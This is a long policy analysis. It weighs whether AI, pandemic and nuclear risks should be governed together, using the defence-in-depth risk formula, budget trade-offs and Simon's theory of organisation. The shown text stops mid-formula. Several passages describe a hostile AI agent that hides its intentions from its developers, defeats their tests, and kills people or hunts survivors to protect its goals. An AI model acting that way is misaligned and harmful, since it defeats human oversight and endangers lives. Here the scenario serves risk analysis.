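# Should AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons be governed together? The case for coordinated safety measures, tested

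## The claim, and how the three risks are governed today

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI). Its signatories want the world to make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity, just as it should for pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". Some people have since gone further, concluding from this comparison that perhaps governments should manage the three risks together.

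The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* got much of its attention because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People from the older fields also signed, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who ran a centre on strategic weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists AI professors from Chinese universities and professors who study pandemics, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

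The signatories agreed on a priority but proposed no treaty, agency or rule. The Center deliberately kept the text short to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A signatory could consistently want one world agency for all three risks, three agencies that work separately, or no new agency at all.

### Like the others, or with the others

Readers can take the statement in two ways. One is that governments should govern AI *like* nuclear weapons or pandemics. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, leaned towards this reading when he argued in the press release that the world had cooperated successfully against nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". Proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, rest on a similar comparison.

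The other is that governments should govern AI *together with* nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, groups climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and extinction by AI as a single problem for collective action.

Neither claim implies the other. AI might closely resemble nuclear weapons and still need its own inspectors, because someone who can measure uranium cannot necessarily test a language model. It could also differ from both nuclear weapons and pandemics and still belong in the same planning office, if that office has to keep food and electricity flowing whatever the cause of the disaster. The strength of the historical analogy therefore matters little to the second claim.

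### Four degrees of coordination

"Together" can mean anything from an annual meeting to a merger. A small town's emergency services are enough to show the range.

The lightest degree of coordination is shared assessment. In a town, the fire chief, the hospital and the water company might write a single list each year of what could go wrong, but keep their own plans. The next degree is shared measures, such as one siren that the town buys to warn of floods, fires and chemical leaks. A cross-domain measure is a shared measure meant to reduce more than one of the risks, or a risk that arises where two of them overlap.

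Standing links between separate bodies go further. Fire, police and ambulance services keep their own chiefs and budgets but staff a common control room and follow fixed procedures for passing calls to each other. The last degree of coordination is a single body for all. Sunnyvale, California, has one Department of Public Safety, which trains the same officers as police and firefighters.

Closer coordination is much harder to set up. A shared list takes a few meetings, whereas a merged agency takes new legislation and, between countries, new treaties. Writers can easily argue for a shared list and then proceed as if they had justified a merged agency.

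### How large a risk

The terms for the size of a disaster are not fully settled. *Societal-scale risk* is the broadest. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks that appeared a few weeks after the statement, distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to an entire society. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had made a similar distinction in a 2022 draft, whose examples included large-scale damage to the financial system or to supply chains. A banking collapse can therefore be a societal-scale harm even if it kills few people.

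A *global catastrophic risk* is narrower. A 2022 law on assessing such threats, now in the U.S. Code, defines it as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests counting an event as catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and adds that recovery remains possible.

An *existential risk* is one from which humanity could not recover, but definitions differ on what that includes. The U.S. Code limits the term to human extinction. Philosophers usually include any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does too, so it counts a permanent AI-backed dictatorship even if everyone survives. The difference matters for AI because several of the outcomes that most worry researchers involve a permanent loss of human control but not necessarily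 extinction.

The 2023 statement mixes these sizes. It refers to extinction from AI, but describes pandemics and nuclear war only as societal-scale risks, which nearly any severe pandemic is. Someone who cares only about extinction and someone who cares about fifty million deaths could both sign it and still disagree about how to split a budget among the three risks.

*Siloed governance* means that each risk has its own laws, agencies, budgets and experts, with little exchange between them. A subject's *regime* is the set of treaties, laws, organisations and habits that govern it, and each of the three risks has one.

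### The nuclear regime

The nuclear regime is the most developed of the three. Its central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 states parties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, states that have them commit to pursue disarmament under Article VI, and the treaty promotes peaceful nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Nine states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them Russian or American, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

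The treaty is backed by inspections that neither of the other regimes can match. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. But inspectors can look only where a state lets them in. In November 2026, Iran was still keeping them out of the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the agency's board, the IAEA therefore could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material that includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

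New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, held each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026, leaving both countries without a binding cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two militaries did agree to reopen a high-level channel that had been shut since 2021. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

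The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. Its parties meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran spent much of the conference accusing each other of breaking international law, and that the chair did not say who had blocked consensus. The treaty's obligations still bind, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. But anyone who offers nuclear cooperation as the model for AI, as Hendrycks did in 2023, now has to say which part of it they mean, because inspection of civilian nuclear material still works across most of the world while limits on the largest arsenals have lapsed.

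### The biological regime

Two bodies of law cover biological risk, one for weapons and one for disease, and they developed separately. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every state has joined. It has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to create one, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A small support unit in Geneva helps members with paperwork and meetings. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme in breach of it, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

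The World Health Organization (WHO) is responsible for natural outbreaks. Its International Health Regulations require a government to notify it within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The WHO can then declare an emergency and issue recommendations, but it cannot compel a country to follow them or to admit investigators. The United States, traditionally the WHO's largest funder, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and its departure took effect a year later.

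After Covid-19, WHO member states negotiated a Pandemic Agreement to fill some of the gaps, including unequal access to vaccines. The World Health Assembly, where those states vote, adopted it in May 2025. Countries had not agreed on how laboratories would share samples of dangerous pathogens, or what the countries supplying them would receive in return, and left both questions to an annex. No state could sign the agreement until the Assembly had adopted that annex, and the agreement takes legal effect only after sixty states have ratified it, so its adoption in 2025 bound nobody. The agreement also explicitly denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

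### The AI regime

AI has the newest regime, and much of it began as company policy. From 2023 the leading developers published safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail but work in broadly the same way. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, tests its models for signs of it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. The company sets the threshold itself and can change it. OpenAI's April 2025 version explicitly allows looser requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

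Legislators have started to back these promises with law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses.

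In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) come largely from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the payments news site The Paypers (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). None of the three requires a developer to get a licence before training a model, whereas a nuclear operator needs one before building a reactor.

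No binding treaty with worldwide membership governs frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states exclude national security. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists these among many initiatives but still calls the global system fragmented. In Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping agreed guardrails for AI were good, but that is not an agreement on specific guardrails.

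National readiness is patchy as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had institutions but were weaker on testing models and checking compliance, and fewer than 30% had a stable system for reporting incidents and near misses. The study may miss confidential arrangements, and it does not measure whether the arrangements it counts reduce risk.

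### What the evidence has to settle

Some subjects fall outside all of these regimes, including AI in nuclear command. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses. The United Nations reported that an early draft at the 2026 nuclear review conference mentioned human control over nuclear weapons and the risks from emerging technologies, but negotiators had removed both references by the fourth version. Washington and Beijing have made political statements about AI in nuclear command, but no treaty covers it. This gap is a reason for someone to address the subject, but it is harder to say whether that requires joint governance or only a better clause in one of the existing regimes.

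The case for governing the three risks together depends largely on whether they are linked. If a change in one alters the probability or the damage of another, experts who study them separately will misestimate the risks. For example, on-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. The pandemic is only part of the reason, since relations between Washington and Moscow were already deteriorating and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. One episode also cannot show how common such links are. Even strong links would first justify shared assessment, the least demanding of the four degrees.

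A shared measure, such as a stockpile or a warning system, must also do more good than the same money would if spent within a single field. Having several uses is not enough, because a measure that helps a little against three dangers may be worth less than one that helps a lot against the worst of them.

The hardest question to test is whether a single body would govern the three risks better than separate ones. Even if the risks are linked and some measures serve several of them, separate agencies that talk to each other could still be enough. To justify a merger, its advocates need cases in which one body did better than linked bodies did, or would have done, with the same money and powers.

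## Theoretical arguments for joint action: shared causes, shared defences, one budget

No controlled experiment can test joint governance, so its supporters have had to argue much of their case from theory. They hold that the three risks share causes, that some defences work against more than one of them, that efforts to reduce them compete for the same money, and that reducing one risk can increase another. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. The arguments also call for quite different amounts of coordination.

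### Shared causes

Emergency managers often plan for floods, fires and earthquakes together because all of them require shelters, radios and hospital beds. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) applies this *all-hazards approach* to global catastrophes. Rumtin Sepasspour, who had worked in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, wrote the report with funding from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

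He proposes two kinds of policy. *Overarching* policy deals with global catastrophic risk as a single set. For example, a government might write one assessment of all the risks, or agree on one procedure for warnings and one plan for recovery. *Cross-cutting* policy starts from an ordinary field of government, such as health, infrastructure or foreign affairs. Officials in that field ask which catastrophes their decisions could make more or less likely, and which could wreck their plans. Overarching policy needs someone responsible for the whole set, whereas a transport ministry could do its part of cross-cutting policy with only a checklist and a few people who understand it.

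One overarching policy is to reduce *risk drivers*, the conditions that raise several risks at once. Rivalry between great powers is probably the clearest example. It makes a nuclear crisis more likely, can make governments reluctant to share information about an outbreak, and gives AI developers a reason to release a system before they have finished testing it. In *Hazards with escalation potential*, written for the United Nations disaster office and several research bodies, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) trace catastrophic risk to human choices about infrastructure, political systems, military capacity and technology. Boyd and Wilson (2025) praised the foresight of a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards, but thought it treated symptoms and neglected the systemic forces behind them. The briefing also left out nuclear war and bioengineered pandemics.

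A catastrophe can itself be a driver of risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the resulting congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack had indirectly removed the precaution that would have prevented the collision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry that one global catastrophe could similarly leave humanity exposed to a second, even if it would have survived either alone.

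Separate agencies tend to undervalue reducing the causes that their risks share. Suppose a diplomatic programme would lower each of three yearly risks by 0.02 percentage points, and a government would fund it only if the gain were at least 0.05 points. Three agencies that each counted only their own risk would reject it, while an official who added up the gains would get 0.06 points and approve it.

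This reasoning has three premises: that a condition raises several risks, that a government can change it at a bearable cost, and that separate bodies ignore the benefits their work has for each other. The second premise is the weak one. Diplomats have been trying to ease rivalry between nuclear powers since the 1940s, and a new office for catastrophic risk would not gain power over that rivalry by listing it as a driver. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether money does more good when spent on underlying factors, clusters of risks or single risks. They also warn that closer global coordination can backfire by making countries more dependent on each other, so that a failure in one place may spread further.

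### Shared defences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' main contribution is a way to see where the same defence might work against several risks. They divide the path to human extinction into three stages, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. If that fails, response can keep it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience, the last layer, lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and recover.

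For any given risk, they call the probability that it gets past prevention *c*. The probability that it then gets past the response is *g*, and the probability that it then defeats resilience as well is *e*. The probability of extinction, *p*, is the product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose, using invented numbers for a nuclear war this century, that *c* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.05. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If better food reserves halve *e* to 0.025, *p* falls to 0.0005. Halving *c* or *g* instead would lower *p* by the same amount.

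Planners should therefore compare proportional cuts rather than absolute ones. Lowering *e* by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, removes a fifth of the extinction risk, while a one-point cut in *c* removes a tenth and a one-point cut in *g* only a twentieth. A government should ask which layer's failure probability it can halve most cheaply. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 because little can be done to keep the damage local after impact, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflection and food instead. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all of them, since the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out. That advice depends on a fairly large budget, and with a small one it may be best to put everything into a single layer.

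The formula covers one risk at a time, so it does not by itself support joint governance. The argument for that comes from comparing the risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified several extinction scenarios by how they get past each layer of defence, and three of those scenarios match the subjects of this report.

| Scenario | How it gets past prevention | How it gets past response | How it gets past resilience |
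|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malice | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Accident | A few people can trigger a huge arsenal | Smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail |
| An AI agent kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Nobody foresaw it | One sudden advance gives it great power | It seeks out the survivors |

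The measures in the prevention column have almost nothing in common. The police track terrorists, engineers fix early-warning systems and developers test models, and none of them could easily do another's job. The resilience measures overlap more, at least in the first two rows, because survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war would need food, water and a way to produce more.

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, base their case for resilience mainly on this overlap. Nuclear wars, asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions could all block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other catastrophes could stop food from moving by closing factories and ports or keeping workers at home. Food stockpiles, local ways of growing food and spare capacity in supply chains would therefore help in many disasters. Some other measures help against fewer risks.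 Protecting the electricity grid from solar storms also protects it from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon, but Baum and Barrett see no use for it against other risks.

A few preventive measures also work against more than one risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that restricting dangerous information could stop many kinds of malicious group, whatever they planned to attack. Baum and Barrett mention a 2013 proposal for one treaty on all catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, with common rules for laboratory safety and for oversight of scientific publications. Still, defences generally have more in common the later they act, which favours joint civil defence more than joint inspection.

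### Where AI breaks the pattern

Food reserves would do much less against a hostile AI. Unlike a virus or fallout, a capable AI agent that wanted nobody to survive could work out where the reserves and refuges were and plan around them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an *agency risk*. Baum and Barrett reach a similar view for a different reason. They expect resilience to help against nearly all global catastrophes, but not against those that kill everyone at the outset, and they give a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as an example.

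If the earlier figures for nuclear war also apply to a pandemic, each has an extinction probability of 0.001. If hostile AI has the same chances of getting past prevention and response, but a 0.9 chance of defeating resilience, its extinction probability is 0.018, and the three add up to 0.020. A programme of reserves and refuges that halves *e* for both nuclear war and pandemics would then remove 0.001, which is half of the risk it was designed to reduce but only 5% of the total.

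A hostile AI also exposes a weakness in the model. The multiplication remains correct, since *g* and *e* already assume that the earlier layers have failed, but it is doubtful that one layer can be strengthened while the others stay as they were. An AI agent could act against all three layers at once by hiding its intentions from its developers, disrupting communications between governments and locating the refuges. A system that has fooled its developers' tests is also probably more capable than average, and so more likely to defeat the later layers. Anyone who estimated *g* and *e* from ordinary disasters would get figures that are far too low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers or between risks.

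The 2020 paper's description of AI is out of date in one respect. It classed hostile AI as an *unseen* risk, one that the people creating it do not know about, because no known algorithm behaved in this way. Developers now have safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities, which puts hostile AI closer to what the paper calls an *accident* risk, where people foresee the harm but do not intend it. Prevention is therefore more feasible than it looked in 2020, but the work is specialised, and officials who stockpile grain or vaccines can contribute little to it.

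Shared defences still work against many dangers from AI. If someone uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen that causes a pandemic, masks, vaccines and food stores work as well as they would in any other pandemic. Experiments are needed to establish how much AI helps such a person. Similarly, backup generators are useful after an attack on a power grid whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Shared defences fail mainly when the AI is itself the adversary, which is the scenario that most worries many of the people who compare AI with nuclear war. Even for the other risks, the value of refuges is uncertain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new refuges would add little, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity some protection.

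### One budget

A government's agencies all draw on one treasury. If the government wants to lower the total risk, it should spend each extra pound where it removes the most risk. If a million pounds would do more good against pandemics than against nuclear accidents, moving the money to pandemics lowers the total risk without extra spending. The move is justified only if someone has compared the two uses of the money, and an agency that knows only one risk cannot make that comparison.

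Baum and Barrett state this formally. They rate an action by dividing the amount it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by its cost. Choosing the best set of actions within a fixed budget is then a *knapsack problem*, like deciding which items to pack when they won't all fit. One large item may be worth more or less than several small ones. They admit that their measure treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, although some would be worse than others.

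A shared measure does not always reduce risk more than a targeted one. Suppose three risks have yearly probabilities of 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.2%, and the budget covers only one of two equally priced measures. A shared measure that cuts each risk by 15% removes 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.12 percentage points. A targeted measure that cuts the largest risk by 30% and leaves the others unchanged also removes 0.12 points.

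Now let the largest risk be 0.8%. The shared measure removes 0.18 points and the targeted one 0.24.

| Yearly risks | Shared measure: 15% off each | Targeted measure: 30% off one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.12 points | 0.12 points |
| 0.8%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.18 points | 0.24 points |
| 0.8%, 0.2%, 0.2%, but nobody knows which risk is the 0.8% | 0.18 points | 0.12 points on average |

With these two measures, the targeted one is better whenever the largest risk makes up more than half of the total, so the case for shared measures weakens as one risk comes to dominate. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), from economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, gives an extreme example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and the next is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest by 10% does more good than halving all the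 others together.

People who disagree about joint measures may therefore be disagreeing about how large each risk is. Someone who believes that AI accounts for nine-tenths of the danger should be unimpressed by a programme that slightly reduces all three risks, however well it works.

In the last row of the table, planners who cannot tell which risk is largest and pick a target at random have a one-in-three chance of removing 0.24 points and a two-in-three chance of removing only 0.06. That averages 0.12, less than the 0.18 from the shared measure, so shared measures are a hedge against this uncertainty. Baum and Barrett make the related point that when an action reduces two risks, it matters less which of them is bigger. A shared assessment also has value, because planners who learn which risk is largest can switch to the targeted measure and gain a further 0.06 points. The assessment is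 worth having if it is right and costs less than that gain. If it is wrong, planners could confidently spend the money on the wrong risk.

Another reason to consider catastrophes together applies when the measures to avert them are very expensive. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each one separately can lead a government to do too much. In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society would be willing to give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one, and averting it costs only 35%, so both projects pass a standard cost-benefit test. But on Martin and Pindyck's scale of welfare, averting just one catastrophe scores best, at −4.62, compared with −4.73 for averting both and −5 for averting neither. Averting both is worse than averting one because paying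 for the first project leaves people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts them more.

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then seeing what money is left can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck construct an example with three catastrophes in which society does best by averting the two lesser ones and accepting the worst. They also applied their method to rough estimates for seven real threats, and the result depended heavily on how risk-averse they assumed society to be. With lower risk aversion, a government should avert bioterrorism but not a climate catastrophe, and with higher risk aversion it should do the reverse. In both cases it should avert nuclear terrorism and a "mega-virus". Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, and AI was not among the seven threats.

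These results have little bearing on today's budgets because they apply to projects large enough to change a whole economy. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, less than a millionth of world output. Spending will have grown since, but it would have to grow enormously before preventing one catastrophe could leave society too poor to prevent another. For now, competition for limited funds is the stronger argument for joint action, though a well-advised finance ministry could settle that competition and leave every specialist agency in place.

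### Side effects

A measure against one risk sometimes raises another. An agency responsible for only one risk may not notice, or may have no reason to care. If a programme cuts pandemic risk by 0.05 points but raises nuclear risk by 0.06 points, the health ministry will report a success even though the country is less safe.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published 2018) gives an example that involves all three risks. Governments could use AI surveillance to catch someone trying to engineer a pandemic. The same systems could help a dictatorship find and repress its opponents. They might also reveal the location of nuclear forces that a state had thought safe from attack. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to use them early, so surveillance that helps prevent pandemics could also raise the risk of nuclear war.

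Side effects can also be helpful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, but might also hinder a terrorist.

Because of these connections, Baum and Barrett favour *integrated assessment*, in which analysts study the risks and the possible measures as one system. An analyst who chooses the best measure for each risk separately will miss how the measures affect each other. Baum and Barrett would instead ask which set of actions lowers total risk the most.

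Their main example is the decision to switch on a superintelligence. It could cause a catastrophe if its goals were unsafe, but might help to prevent several others if they were safe. The right decision therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose all other risks come to 5%, and the superintelligence would cut them to 2% but add a 2% risk of its own. Switching it on would lower the total from 5% to 4%. If the other risks came to only 1%, switching it on would be a mistake even if it removed them completely. An AI laboratory cannot make this comparison without good estimates of the risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

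The sum also leaves out a third option, which is to wait while people make the machine safer. The sum is easy to abuse because a company that wants to launch has an interest in exaggerating every other danger, which is a reason for outsiders to do the assessment. Even then, we can rely on the numbers only so far, because a small change in any of them could reverse the answer.

To deal with side effects, governments need to show each plan to experts on the other risks before it goes ahead, and those experts need enough standing to get it changed. A shared list isn't enough for this, but a merger isn't necessary, because a fixed procedure between separate bodies could do it. Whether a single agency would do it better is a question about structure.

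### Slow accumulation

So far each risk has been a distinct event with its own cause. Liu and colleagues think this picture is too narrow. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside threat, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in the society the hazard strikes, such as badly built houses. For Liu and colleagues, the hazard does the killing, while the vulnerability explains the way people die. Exposure means that the two meet, as when the badly built houses stand in an earthquake zone.

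Governments usually organise by hazard, but a society can become so fragile that a minor shock can bring it down. Liu and colleagues argue that many past civilisations fell slowly, through several weaknesses at once. Removing the spectacular hazards might then provide only "symbolic" safety. Humanity could prevent both a nuclear war and a pandemic and still succumb to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later.

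Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, develops a similar idea for AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In the paper's scenario of accumulative risk, set in 2040, AI has filled the media with convincing fakes, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and made surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information will not cooperate with the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

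Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent, which it would have to be to count as existential. The scenario is also a thought experiment without probabilities. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the hypothesis, and leaves how to decide when accumulated harm has become critical to later work.

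Even so, both papers show that when governance is divided by hazard, often no one is responsible for vulnerabilities. For example, the world's reliance on a handful of staple crops would be dangerous in a nuclear winter, in an outbreak of engineered crop disease, or if a cyberattack halted shipping. A nuclear regulator, a health ministry and an AI safety institute all have some reason to care about this reliance, but none has the job of reducing it. Kasirzadeh sees the same problem within AI policy, where people who work on social harms and people who work on catastrophic ones use different terms and methods, and risks can build up unnoticed between them.

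This supports joint work, though not necessarily on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons as a group. If governments organised by vulnerability, the natural units would be food, electricity, public trust and the like. The people responsible for electricity would consider solar storms and cyberattacks as well as nuclear war, and might have little to do with those testing a language model for deception. In its summary of the 2023 report on escalating hazards, UNDRR, the UN disaster office, suggests a middle course in which governments concentrate on traits the worst hazards share, such as the ability to affect many systems at once and to get around established ways of coping.

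Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards would be so overwhelming that vulnerability hardly matters, and that governments can only tackle these directly. Their example is a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable, and a hostile superintelligence might come close. They also concede that including vulnerabilities makes it harder to frame a response, and they leave open whether the benefits justify the added difficulty. Their very long list of vulnerabilities includes insecure computer chips, distrust of governments and the lack of an asteroid defence, and supporters of almost any public policy could claim that it reduces something on the list. The budget argument applies here too, and for most of these weaknesses nobody has even a rough estimate of how much fixing them would reduce risk.

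Governments also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. Liu and colleagues point to the American policy of being ready to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, even though the warning systems can be wrong. The military accepts a higher risk of accidental war in order to deter a deliberate one. A joint office could list launch-on-warning as the top vulnerability, but the people who could end the policy already know the danger.

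## Theoretical arguments about structure: one body, linked bodies or separate ones

Even if one office compares all three risks, the agencies that manage them could merge, work through standing links or stay apart. Social scientists have studied versions of this choice since the 1940s, but none of the classic theories was designed for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, so each needs some adapting.

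### Group the tasks that interact most

The social scientist Herbert Simon pointed out in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that every group effort involves specialisation, because two people cannot do the same thing in the same place at the same time. Organisers can only choose how to divide the work. A government that merged its nuclear, health and AI agencies would still employ some people who count uranium and others who study viruses, and it would still have to decide how to group them.

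*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a way to decide between one body, linked bodies and separate ones. Simon imagines a building with perfect outside insulation, thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is even throughout the building.

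Heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* at a rate *r*ᵢⱼ per degree of difference. This rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and nothing outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building.

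Simon compares the boundaries between departments to the walls in his example. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant needs constant contact with the laboratory that analyses the samples, but almost none with someone testing a language model for deception. Someone testing whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, however, needs to consult a virologist, perhaps every week. This pattern of contact favours separate bodies with a standing link between AI and biology. The thermometers correspond to shared assessment, since each agency needs only summary figures on most of the others' work.

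How much agencies communicate is an unreliable guide to where to divide them. Staff in separate agencies may rarely talk because their problems are unconnected, or because an old division keeps them apart. Simon also had to make an exception when he applied the idea to the economy, because consumption has strong links to most other sectors. AI may be a similar exception, as a general-purpose technology that biologists, soldiers and hackers all use. A weak link can also become strong within hours, for example if a cyberattack puts false data into a nuclear warning system, and an annual exchange of summary figures would then be useless.

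### Effort drifts to what managers can measure

A merged agency would have several jobs, some much easier for its minister to check than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening example is proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or creative thinking. In the model, an employer may do better to pay a flat wage, and the case for rewarding any one task weakens as a worker's other tasks become harder to measure.

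Budgets and political praise can influence agencies much as commissions influence employees. Nuclear inspectors can report thousands of field checks a year and measure enriched uranium in kilograms. A health agency can count vaccine doses. An AI institute that spent the year studying whether a model hides its intentions may have nothing to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that critics of the analogy stress how hard AI is to detect and how much people disagree about its risks. A director defending a single budget for all three fields would be tempted to move staff from deception research to inspections.

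Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. Paying someone by a noisy measure exposes them to luck, and they want compensation for it. The cost is

½ × *r* × α² × σ²

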